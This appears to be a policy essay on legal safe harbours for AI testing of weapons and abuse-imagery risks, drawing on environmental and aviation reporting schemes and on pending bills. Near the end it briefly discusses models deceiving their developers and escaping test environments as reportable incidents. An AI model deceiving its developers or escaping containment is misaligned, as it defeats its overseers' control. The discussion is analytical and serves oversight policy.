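Companies objected that the federal policy still made them hand over what they had saved by not complying and left them unsure about prosecution, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004). From 1994 onwards, at least 20 states passed their own audit laws. Some of these laws grant immunity from penalties for violations that a company reports, and others create a privilege that keeps the audit report out of court. EPA has consistently refused to create such a privilege, which makes sense because a privilege can hide evidence from people harmed by the pollution, whereas the federal policy only reduces what the government collects.

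#### What companies disclosed

Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the federal policy between 1997 and 2003, but most of what they reported was minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these cases with violations EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were less likely to involve emissions, and over 90% were failures to report something or keep proper records. Some were serious, including illegal shipments of hazardous waste and missing air-pollution equipment.

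Companies may have avoided the expensive audits that would find serious problems, or fixed those problems without reporting them. Pfaff and Sanchirico also speculate that some companies confessed to small violations to distract regulators from larger ones. The figures can't show which explanation is right. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI developer could likewise report a dozen trivial jailbreaks but fail to disclose that its model helps users make toxins.

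EPA has since built a web portal, eDisclosure, which it says automatically processes many of the more routine disclosures. Software can't handle a transcript about a pathogen the way it handles a late form, because someone with expert knowledge has to read the transcript.

#### Whether they became cleaner

Michael Toffel, a business professor at Harvard, and Jodi Short, then a law professor at Georgetown, studied what happened after companies disclosed their own violations. They combined Clean Air Act inspection records from 1991 to 2003 with data on one-time releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and leaking tanks. On average, these releases declined at facilities that had disclosed a violation and committed to policing themselves, and regulators inspected those facilities less. Both effects were strong at facilities with clean compliance records, but they found no evidence of either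 at facilities with poor ones.

In the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Toffel and Short (2011) again found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that reported themselves. Those companies also improved their compliance and environmental performance, which Toffel and Short take as a sign that the companies deserved the reduced scrutiny.

The decline in reported toxic releases is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the policy was the cause. Companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may have been improving anyway. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but not remove it. Facilities also report their own releases, so some of the decline could be due to poor reporting.

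The economist Sarah Stafford also found in 2007 that disclosure led to fewer inspections of hazardous-waste facilities. In her data, however, facilities with poor records gained more from disclosing than those with good ones. If that is right, a company hiding serious violations might disclose a minor one to avoid inspections.

Companies can't be sure that reporting themselves will make regulators less suspicious. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models give AI developers reason to worry about this too.

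#### How much depended on inspections

A company has more to gain from disclosing a violation if it expects an inspector to find it. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. Short and Toffel found that facilities disclosed more if they had recently faced enforcement or had immunity for what they reported. Other researchers found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the disclosure policy, so the question isn't settled.

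Inspections also seem to affect whether companies keep their promises. In later work on hundreds of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, Short found that commitments to self-policing improved compliance only under certain conditions. Watching companies worked better than warning them, according to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Facilities with poor records were again less likely to keep their commitments.

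The environmental results are hard to apply to AI mainly because federal testing of models is voluntary, so a developer that hides a bad result has little reason to fear that an inspector will find it. Environmental permits also limit how much a factory may emit, but no rule sets how much help a model may give with a weapon. A developer could therefore find it hard to know when it had something to report, or when it had fixed the problem.

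### Aviation reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that pilots would be reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

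Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. NASA's analysts read each one and may phone the reporter to ask questions. They then remove details that would identify the reporter, and return the date-stamped part of the form that has the reporter's name on it. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, and publishes many of the anonymised reports in a database.

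#### What a reporter gets

FAA rules bar the agency from using a report sent to NASA, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. The agency can still bring a case if it learns of the violation another way. Even then, it won't fine the person who reported it or suspend their licence if they can prove they sent the report within ten days, though the violation stays on their record.

This relief from penalties applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the person responsible for another one in the previous five years. It doesn't apply to conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence. The system doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

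NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since the system began. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Some people undoubtedly report mainly to protect their licences, but their descriptions of hazards, such as a confusing runway sign, are just as useful.

#### Whether flying became safer

Flying has become much safer since 1976, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the reports, because better radar, cockpit warning systems and training also helped. Toffel and Short note that in 2004 Congress's audit office found that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" for measuring the reporting system's overall effectiveness. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure either, because an increase may mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they are more willing to admit them.

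There is better evidence that people trust the system than that it has reduced accidents. They have kept using it for fifty years, and individual reports have led to corrections of charts and procedures, which is a real achievement, though a more modest one than a measured fall in accidents.

#### Limits of the comparison with AI

The system protects individuals, whereas most proposals for AI would protect companies. An AI version might work best for the engineers and outside testers who see things go wrong, such as someone who notices that a cyber test has an open connection to the internet.

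Anonymity would also be harder to achieve. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft in the United States, but only a few companies build the most advanced models. If an agency published an anonymous report about a new model's unusual skill in virology, readers could probably guess whose model it was. The agency would also have to withhold the hazardous details, so other developers would learn less from the report.

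The choice of NASA also suggests a weakness in current arrangements. The federal centre that tests AI models cannot punish developers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls. A promise not to pass reports to the export-control office would help, but having a separate agency receive them would be more convincing.

### Testing models for child sexual abuse imagery

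A tester who asks an image model for child sexual abuse material may commit a serious crime if the model complies. In Britain, making or possessing such an image is illegal even if a computer generated it. The Home Office minister responsible for the change in the law wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that companies were "legally blocked" from testing what their models could produce, or faced significant legal risk if they tried.

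The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, also wanted the change. It explained in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that a tester could commit an offence by inadvertently creating an illegal image. The charity acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). It found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

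These figures show that the problem is growing, but not how much of it better testing would prevent. Some offenders use models specially adapted to make abuse images. Possessing such a model was not itself a crime when Parliament debated the new law, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). A developer that tests its own product can make it harder to misuse but can't inspect every altered copy.

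#### The British scheme

The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create a defence for people whom the government has authorised to investigate whether someone built or adapted technology to make prohibited material, or to test whether it could be used that way.

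The defence can cover more than images of children. The list of offences includes possessing extreme pornography, creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent, and possessing a manual on child abuse. The government widened an earlier version of the clause partly so that testers could check whether a model gives advice on grooming. The scheme can therefore protect tests that produce dangerous text, which is also what most biological and chemical evaluations produce.

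The Secretary of State can attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may also set fees for testers and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. Ministers wanted the power to create this offence in case an authorised tester seriously failed to follow the safety conditions, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). AI developers, government departments and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could become testers. The government promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks, protect sensitive data and support the people who have to look at the results.

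Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives the Secretary of State the power to create the defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The government isn't publicly known to have made any. Until it does, a company can't rely on the Act as permission to test.

The Act also shows why authorisation in advance is useful. It creates a separate offence of making or possessing an AI tool adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, though this offence was not yet in force in late August. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they acted to prevent or investigate crime. A well-meaning tester might succeed with that defence, but only after the police had charged her. An authorised tester would know her legal position before she started testing.

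The scheme permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer that would rather not know the results can still avoid it. Some campaigners thought the government should do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Parliament votes on the regulations but not on individual authorisations, and section 111 doesn't oblige the government to publish a list of testers. The public should at least be able to find out which companies have permission to produce illegal material, though there may be good reasons to keep some details private.

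#### OpenAI's request to the Justice Department

US federal law also makes it a crime to produce or possess child sexual abuse material, with no general exception for testing AI. In the October 2025 letter on export authorisations, Lehane asked the Justice Department to give "responsible AI companies" immunity for legitimate child-safety testing. The companies would work under "strict containment", using protocols cleared by the department's Child Exploitation and Obscenity Section or a "similarly reputable" body, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit.

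| | British scheme | OpenAI's request |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the tester | The Secretary of State | Not specified |
| Who approves the protocol | The Secretary of State, through conditions on the authorisation | A Justice Department section or a reputable outside body |
| Who can qualify | Developers, charities and government departments | "Responsible AI companies" |
| What the tester gets | A defence to listed offences | Immunity |
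| What happens if the tester breaks the conditions | Loss of authorisation, and possibly a fine | Not specified |
| Status in late 2026 | Power in force, but no regulations known | No known grant of immunity |

The British government would approve the organisation and could set conditions on how it works, whereas OpenAI asked for approval only of the protocol. A good protocol is of limited use if the company following it has poor security or a history of ignoring its own rules. Lehane's word "responsible" suggests that some companies wouldn't qualify, but he doesn't say who would decide.

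The request also excludes independent researchers and charities, unless they work for a qualifying company. The British scheme can include them, which matters because a developer shouldn't be the only organisation that can lawfully check its own product.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children knows the subject well and might clear protocols faster than a government department. But whoever clears a protocol decides whether prosecutors overlook conduct that is normally a serious crime, and the centre, as a private organisation, doesn't answer to voters. It would be safer for the centre to advise and the department to decide.

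The Justice Department could offer only a non-enforcement policy, because immunity would require an act of Congress. The British defence, once it exists, will be stronger because courts will have to apply it whatever prosecutors think of the test.

#### How far the comparison goes

Testing whether an AI model can generate child abuse imagery is the closest match for a national-security evaluation, because a successful test of either kind can produce something illegal. The match is imperfect because an honest tester who works only with text already faces little risk under the biological and chemical weapons laws. Authorising testers would help more with export controls, which a person can break without meaning harm.

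Harmful images are also easier to contain than dangerous biological information. A tester can usually record that the model failed, delete the picture and report a score. An expert who has read a workable method for making a toxin will still know it after the file is deleted, and the engineers may need the details to repair the safeguards. An authorisation for biological testing would therefore have to cover who runs the test, who reads the results and how they share them.

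### The conditions that recur

The environmental and aviation schemes seem most likely to have worked, since both have been widely used and regulators have kept them for decades. Both require prompt reporting. A company has 21 days after discovering a violation to tell EPA, and a pilot normally has ten days to send NASA a report. EPA also encourages companies to find violations early by reserving its full discount for those that look for them systematically.

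Neither scheme offers complete protection. EPA still collects the money a company saved by breaking the rules, and the FAA can still record a violation. Both deny relief to at least some repeat offenders and exclude the most serious cases. Under similar rules, a developer that reported a near-miss would qualify for leniency, but one whose model had broken into another company's systems might not. That would limit the benefit to developers, because the incidents they most fear reporting are often the serious ones.

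Both schemes reduce the penalties the government would otherwise impose, but they don't stop an injured person from suing over the harm. The 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information doesn't stop such suits either. State audit privileges are the exception, and they are the part of environmental leniency that EPA resisted.

The government can also find violations on its own. EPA has inspectors, and the FAA can investigate a pilot without seeing the NASA report. This may be the hardest condition to reproduce for AI. Congress could fairly easily copy the deadlines and exclusions into a statute, but it would also have to give an agency the staff and access to test models whose developers had reported nothing.

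## The arguments for and against, premise by premise

Supporters of a safe harbour for national-security evaluations disagree about the details, but their case rests on five premises:

1. Testing prevents serious harm.
2. Current law reaches tests that people run in good faith.
3. This legal exposure makes tests fewer, slower or worse.
4. Guidance, faster licences or government-run tests would not be enough.
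5. Lawmakers can protect testing without inviting much abuse.

The case for a safe harbour holds only if all five premises are true. A premise can also be true of one law and false of another, so a good argument for relief from export controls may be weak when applied to nuclear secrecy law.

### Does testing prevent harm?

A test prevents harm when it finds a danger and somebody fixes it in time. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a good example that didn't involve testing a chatbot. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders to avoid selling anyone part of a dangerous pathogen. A team from institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain exposed weaknesses that AI could exploit to defeat this screening, and helped to patch them. Anthropic's nuclear filter similarly came out of its partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration.

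Nobody can show that either fix stopped an attack. In December 2025, Bloomfield and colleagues thought frontier models probably still lacked the critical skills for making a biological weapon, but warned that this might soon change. They want thorough testing before release because a model can reach users around the world at once, whereas older dual-use technologies might take years to spread through supply chains.

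Testing before release also cannot identify every risk on its own, according to researchers quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. For example, outside testers examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but another company reported a jailbreak within days.

Testing can show that a model is dangerous more reliably than it can show that a model is safe. If a model gives a tester real help with a toxin, the company knows the model can provide that help, whereas a tester who gets no help can't rule out that an attacker with more time or a better jailbreak may still succeed. Testing is therefore worth doing even if it misses half of all dangerous models, but no law should treat a pass as proof of safety.

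### Which laws reach an honest test?

Export controls clearly create legal risk for evaluators, because a person can break them without meaning any harm. But colleagues from most allied countries can usually see the material without a licence, unless it is military enough to fall under the State Department's rules.

Most of the other laws pose less of a threat to a tester who works with text on authorised systems, because liability under them depends largely on what she intended or knew. A broad immunity for "CBRN testing" would mostly protect people from prosecutions that should fail anyway.

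Supporters can reasonably reply that people may fear prosecution even if it would fail. An employee who faces a possible 20-year sentence under the ban on supporting weapons programmes may not want to rely on a law professor's view that the ban shouldn't cover testing. But a clear answer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would deal with that fear without an exemption.

### Is there evidence of deterrence?

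Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the licensing rules leave a company with three bad options. It can delay its release while it waits for a licence, restrict the test to US citizens and get a worse evaluation, or go ahead and risk a violation. They add that some companies may narrow their biosecurity testing. The argument makes sense if licences take longer than the tests.

This is still an argument about incentives, since Bloomfield and colleagues cite no test that a company delayed, narrowed or cancelled because of export law, and no penalty for a good-faith evaluation. Their evidence that companies feel the problem is an October 2025 letter in which OpenAI's chief lobbyist asked for export authorisations (Lehane, 2025). The letter shows that OpenAI wanted relief, but it is little evidence of which tests the rules had changed.

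The ordinary export rules don't seem to stop large developers from testing. All four developers that disclosed expert-level biology results in the summer of 2025 were subject to those rules. The DNA-screening team also worked across three countries, although it may have needed few or no licences because all three belong to the Australia Group. Large developers may still be leaving useful specialists out of their tests, which outsiders would find hard to see.

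The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is the clearest case of export law excluding foreign testers. But it was a special order aimed at one company's models, so it is weak evidence of how the ordinary rules affect testing.

The evidence of deterrence is better for other kinds of testing. The British government changed the law on child sexual abuse imagery partly because it thought companies could not safely test their models. Longpre and colleagues reported that some outside researchers avoided sensitive topics, but those researchers mostly feared losing access, which an export exemption would not prevent. In cyber testing, even OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face had led to no criminal charges by mid-October 2026.

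Better evidence would be easy to collect. Developers could state in their system cards whether they had excluded any expert from a test, or withheld results from any expert, because of nationality. BIS and its State Department counterpart know how many licence applications concern AI evaluations and how long each one took, and they could publish the totals without naming anyone. For now, it is plausible that export law makes some tests slower or worse, but there is much less support for the claim that it reduces the number of tests.

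### Would something simpler be enough?

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend guidance as the first step. It would help most where companies are unsure what the law requires, but it would not help a company that knows it needs a licence, such as one that wants to show controlled results to a South African virologist.

Faster licensing would help that company. If the agencies guaranteed an answer within ten days, a developer could apply at the start of a four-week test and still use the expert. But an unexpected result could still force the company to apply again, as it can under existing multi-year authorisations.

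The government could also run the tests itself. A bill published by the House Science Committee (2026) in June would create a process for voluntary agreements to evaluate frontier systems. It would also make a federal director responsible for evaluating defences against jailbreaks, data leaks and "model extraction", in which someone copies a model by questioning it repeatedly. Government experts may get security clearances more easily than a company's staff, and for nuclear weapons they are the only people who can properly judge the model's answers.

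But developers test repeatedly while they train a model and after each repair, so they can't send every version to Washington and wait for the results. If officials return a detailed account of what went wrong, the company needs permission to show any controlled parts to foreign engineers. If they return only a score, the engineers may not know what to fix, as Anthropic's may not after a nuclear-risk evaluation. The federal testing centre would also need far more money.

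Guidance and quicker licences would probably solve most of the problem for a large developer with a stable team. They would work less well when a company needs a specialist at short notice, especially one from a country outside the Australia Group, or when its results are military enough to fall under the State Department's rules. Those cases could justify a narrow exemption.

### Can lawmakers prevent abuse?

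Safe harbours have a good chance of succeeding if they protect only the act of testing. An agency can specify who may see the results, how the company must store them and what records it must keep. The main danger is that a company could describe ordinary product development as evaluation so that foreign engineers can work with controlled information.

That would be hard to spot from a transcript, because a safety team and a team building a product for drug companies might both ask a model to design a biological sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues would also exempt "mitigations", meaning work to fix the dangers that tests find. This is sensible, because finding a danger is of little use if the right engineers can't fix it. But fixing a model can look much like training it for any other purpose.

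The audits that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest would catch some abuse, as long as the auditors understand the work. If an agency approved the protocol in advance, the auditors could check whether the company had followed it, which is simpler than working out the company's motives afterwards.

Abuse of a safe harbour is much harder to prevent if it protects a company from paying for harm its model later causes, because that protection can remove the company's incentive to make the model safe.

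### What a profit-seeking company would do

Suppose a company is deciding whether to test a model before release. The figures are invented, and all are in millions of dollars:

- The test costs 2.
- There is a one in ten chance that the model is dangerous, and the test will reveal it if so.
- Fixing a dangerous model costs 20 and removes the harm.
- Releasing a dangerous model without fixing it costs the company 400 in damages.
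- The test carries an expected legal cost of 50, because it might break export law.

If the company skips the test, its expected cost is a tenth of 400, or 40. If it tests and fixes any problem, it pays 2 for the test, 50 in expected legal costs and an average of 2 for repairs, or 54 in total. The company therefore skips a test that would have prevented all the harm. If the law exempts the act of testing, the company avoids the 50 in legal costs, and the total falls to 4.

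More generally, the company tests if

*c + L + pF < pD*

where *c* is the cost of the test, *L* its expected legal cost, *p* the chance that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of fixing it and *D* the damages. With these figures, the company tests whenever *L* is below 36. A full exemption isn't strictly necessary, because guidance that cut the legal cost from 50 to 30 would also change the decision.

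Liability shields have very different effects:

| Rule | Skip the test | Test and fix | Test but don't fix | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 40 | 54 | 92 | Skip |
| Testing exempt, full liability | 40 | 4 | 42 | Test and fix |
| Testing exempt, unconditional liability shield | 0 | 4 | 2 | Skip |
| Testing exempt, shield for any company that tests | 40 | 4 | 2 | Test but don't fix |
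| Testing exempt, shield only for testing and fixing | 40 | 4 | 42 | Test and fix |

A company with an unconditional shield no longer pays for harm, so it has no financial reason to look for danger. If it skips the test, the victims bear an expected loss of 40.

If the shield depends on testing alone, the company runs the test to avoid the liability of 40. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, repairing it would cost 20 and save the company nothing, because the shield already protects it. The company therefore releases the model unrepaired, and the victims are no better off than if it had never tested.

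A shield that requires both testing and fixing avoids this problem, but the exemption alone gets the company to do both. In the example the repair always works, so no harm is left for the shield to cover. If some repairs failed, the shield would leave victims uncompensated for the remaining harm, even though the company would probably have tested without it.

#### What the figures leave out

The argument depends mostly on the expected legal cost of 50, and nobody has measured the actual cost. If that cost were 10, testing would cost 14 and the company would test under current law. Civil fines for a few violations come to a few million dollars, so they could hardly justify a figure of 50 by themselves. A company might still estimate a cost that high if it feared losing the right to export.

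The example also assumes that victims can collect damages. If courts awarded them the full 400 in only one case in twenty, the company's expected cost of skipping the test would be 2, less than the 4 it would spend on testing even with an exemption. A start-up with only 30 in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost of skipping would be 3, and an exemption alone wouldn't give it enough reason to test either.

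A real company could also run a weaker test. Suppose it could use only US staff, at a cost of 2 and with no legal risk, but would catch only half of the dangerous models. Its average cost would be 23, made up of 2 for the test, 1 for repairs and 20 for harm from the models it missed. That is less than the 40 for skipping the test or the 54 for a full test, so under current law the company would choose the weaker one.

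This version fits the evidence better, since large developers do test and the doubt is about whom they leave out. Guidance is also less likely to be enough in this version, because the company would choose the full test only if the legal cost fell below 19. With an exemption, the full test costs 4 and is clearly the better choice.

### Objections to the protection itself

#### Companies may run token tests

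A company that only wants legal protection has a reason to run the cheapest test that qualifies. It could ask a model thirty short questions about toxins, avoid any laboratory study, and still keep the certificate. The Future Society warned about this kind of behaviour, which it called "liability-washing", and other comments that NTIA collected made similar points. The Cordell Institute, a policy centre, warned against "AI half-measures", procedural requirements that are necessary but not enough to make a company accountable.

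Token testing matters more when the reward for it is larger. Under an export exemption, a company that asks thirty easy questions gains only the right to show the thirty answers to a foreign colleague. The same test would be far more valuable to the company if it also protected it from 400 million dollars in damages.

If lawmakers offered a liability shield, someone would have to judge the quality of each test. Making auditors share liability for bad audits could give them a reason to refuse token ones. The Future Society favoured sharing liability among developers, auditors and the businesses that deploy AI, but opposed putting it all on auditors because that would wrongly assume they can audit for novel risks. Auditing for such risks is a serious difficulty because there is no agreed way to measure uplift.

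#### Weapons information may leak

More testing with more people creates more opportunities for a leak, and a company may not bear the full cost if one happens. Suppose a full test costs the company $4 million and creates a 1% chance of a leak that would do $1 billion of harm to the public. The expected harm is $10 million, which raises the true cost of the test to $14 million. Testing would still be worthwhile if the alternative was an expected loss of $40 million. If the chance of a leak was 4%, the true cost would be $44 million, and the public would be better off without the test. The company might run it anyway, because it would still pay only $4 million.

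Nationality rules are a crude way to prevent this. A US citizen with a grudge can read the whole file without a licence, and the Commerce Department's rules already let people from most allied countries see much of it. Encryption, access logs and a short list of readers would probably work better. An exemption that required these measures might even improve security at companies that now rely mainly on checking nationality.

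The objection is stronger for military results that fall under the State Department's rules, because the exemption would widen access to those results the most and leaking them would do the most harm. An agency could reasonably offer a broad exemption for ordinary controlled information and require individual approval for the most dangerous files.

#### Large companies may benefit most

Screening, record-keeping and audits cost roughly the same whether a company tests one model a year or twenty. A large developer can spread that cost over many tests and probably already employs export lawyers. A start-up might find the exemption too expensive to use. If customers or officials came to see approval as a sign of quality, the start-up would also look less trustworthy than its approved rivals.

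But large companies have an advantage under the current system too, because they can more easily afford lawyers and long-term licences. A simple exemption could narrow the gap. Agencies could approve evaluators as well as developers, so a small company could hire an approved evaluator instead of building its own compliance department. The approval would have to let the evaluator share its findings with the small company's engineers so that the engineers could fix any problems.

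OpenAI's proposal to give liability protection to partners of the federal testing centre would be worse for competition. Only five developers are known to have testing agreements with the centre, which has little money to take on more. A small company could remain subject to state laws that no longer applied to its larger rivals, only because the centre lacked the capacity to test its models.

#### The public may lose bargaining power

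Companies have less reason to accept new duties once they have the legal relief they want. Bullock (2026) has a related concern about the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it preempts state laws so broadly.

A testing exemption doesn't have to be part of such a large bargain. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft also covers workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. The export agencies could create an exemption by changing their own rules, and Congress could still bargain with preemption and liability relief.

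Threatening to prosecute honest testers is also a poor way to bargain with companies, because it discourages work that the government wants done. Companies have other reasons to negotiate. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A company that wants a national law should be willing to accept some duties to get one.

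Agencies could keep more leverage by making an exemption expire after several years unless they renew it. They would have to avoid very short extensions, which have made the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law hard to rely on.

#### "Good faith" may be too vague

A rule that protects everyone who tests in "good faith" makes officials judge motives. A company can use a loose definition to excuse reckless work, but under a strict one a researcher can't know whether she qualifies until a prosecutor or judge decides. Bloomfield and colleagues refer to "bona fide" evaluations without defining the term, though their proposed conditions would serve much of the purpose of a definition.

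Rules about conduct would be clearer than rules about intent. A tester could qualify for the safe harbour by registering a protocol, naming the people who will see the results, storing the results securely and reporting serious findings to an agency, all of which officials could check. The rules would still need to exclude anyone who knowingly used the protection as cover for weapons work or commercial development.

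Registration suits a planned CBRN evaluation better than an accidental discovery. A researcher who gets a dangerous answer by accident has no registered protocol to cite. She could instead get protection if she stopped, kept the answer secure and reported it promptly.

### If testing becomes compulsory

Some lawmakers want to require testing, which would remove the need to reward companies for volunteering. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 18 September 2026, according to Gottheimer's press release on Targeted News Service. Developers of powerful models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The agency would assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical,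 biological or radiological weapons.

Gottheimer had already criticised Trump's testing order in June, when he said in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He wanted companies to share dangerous models with the government and relevant infrastructure operators before release. His bill contradicts the administration's policy, since the order rules out mandatory licensing. He will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

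#### Why an exemption would still matter

The Act would have the NSA do the testing, which removes some legal problems. NSA staff can work with classified information, and the results would not have to pass through a company's foreign employees during the test. But the developer would presumably keep running its own tests to find problems before the NSA did, and its engineers would have to fix any that the NSA found. Export law could still restrict who worked on those tests and repairs. Mills mentions no protection for developers' own tests.

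Requiring the developer to test would not solve this either. A developer can obey both a duty to test and a ban on sharing the results with foreigners by using only US staff. In the example, that test costs 23 and misses half of the dangerous models. If the law accepted the US-only test, the developer would have no reason to run the full test, which costs 54. With an exemption, the full test would cost only 4. A requirement could therefore ensure that developers test, with an exemption improving the tests they run.

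Congress could deal with this by stating in the same bill that a company may share what it must to test or repair a model, subject to the usual security conditions. Otherwise a company would have to argue that the new duty overrides the export rules by implication, and courts are generally reluctant to read one statute as cancelling part of another.

If testing were mandatory, the case for a liability shield would be much weaker, because the public would not need to give up victims' claims to get companies to cooperate. A company could still fairly complain if the government made it hand over a model and then used the results to punish honest mistakes. Congress could limit that use of the results without limiting lawsuits over harm to other people.

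#### Other compulsory schemes

Who does the testing would affect which legal problems remain. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced that September, would put the programme in the Energy Department. The department's experts, unlike ordinary outside evaluators, can lawfully judge a nuclear weapon design. Biometric Update reports that developers could not release a covered model without complying.

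Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, relies on independent assessors. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the Great American AI Act draft, introduced it with four other sponsors on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Private assessors would have much the same trouble with export controls and nuclear secrecy as today's outside evaluators, so an exemption would matter more under this bill than if the NSA did the testing.

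States are also moving towards compulsory checks. Illinois passed a frontier AI law in July 2026 that requires third-party audits, according to Mills. However, a state can't exempt auditors from federal export law.

A legal duty can make testing close to compulsory without mentioning it. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would create a duty of care for AI companies, and a company could hardly show that it had taken care to prevent a catastrophe if it had never measured the risk.

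Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when a required test reveals a problem. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, a model's deception of its own developer would count as a critical safety incident, except in a test designed to draw out that behaviour. The exception is sensible because it lets developers look for deception without having to report an incident every time they find it.

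According to the same commentary, whose author is not a lawyer, a model escaping from its test environment would count as a loss of control even if it harmed nobody. The government should hear about an escape, since a model that gets out of one test may get out of another. But if reporting an escape automatically led to a penalty, developers would have a reason to design cyber tests that their models were unlikely to escape from, including by making the tests too easy.
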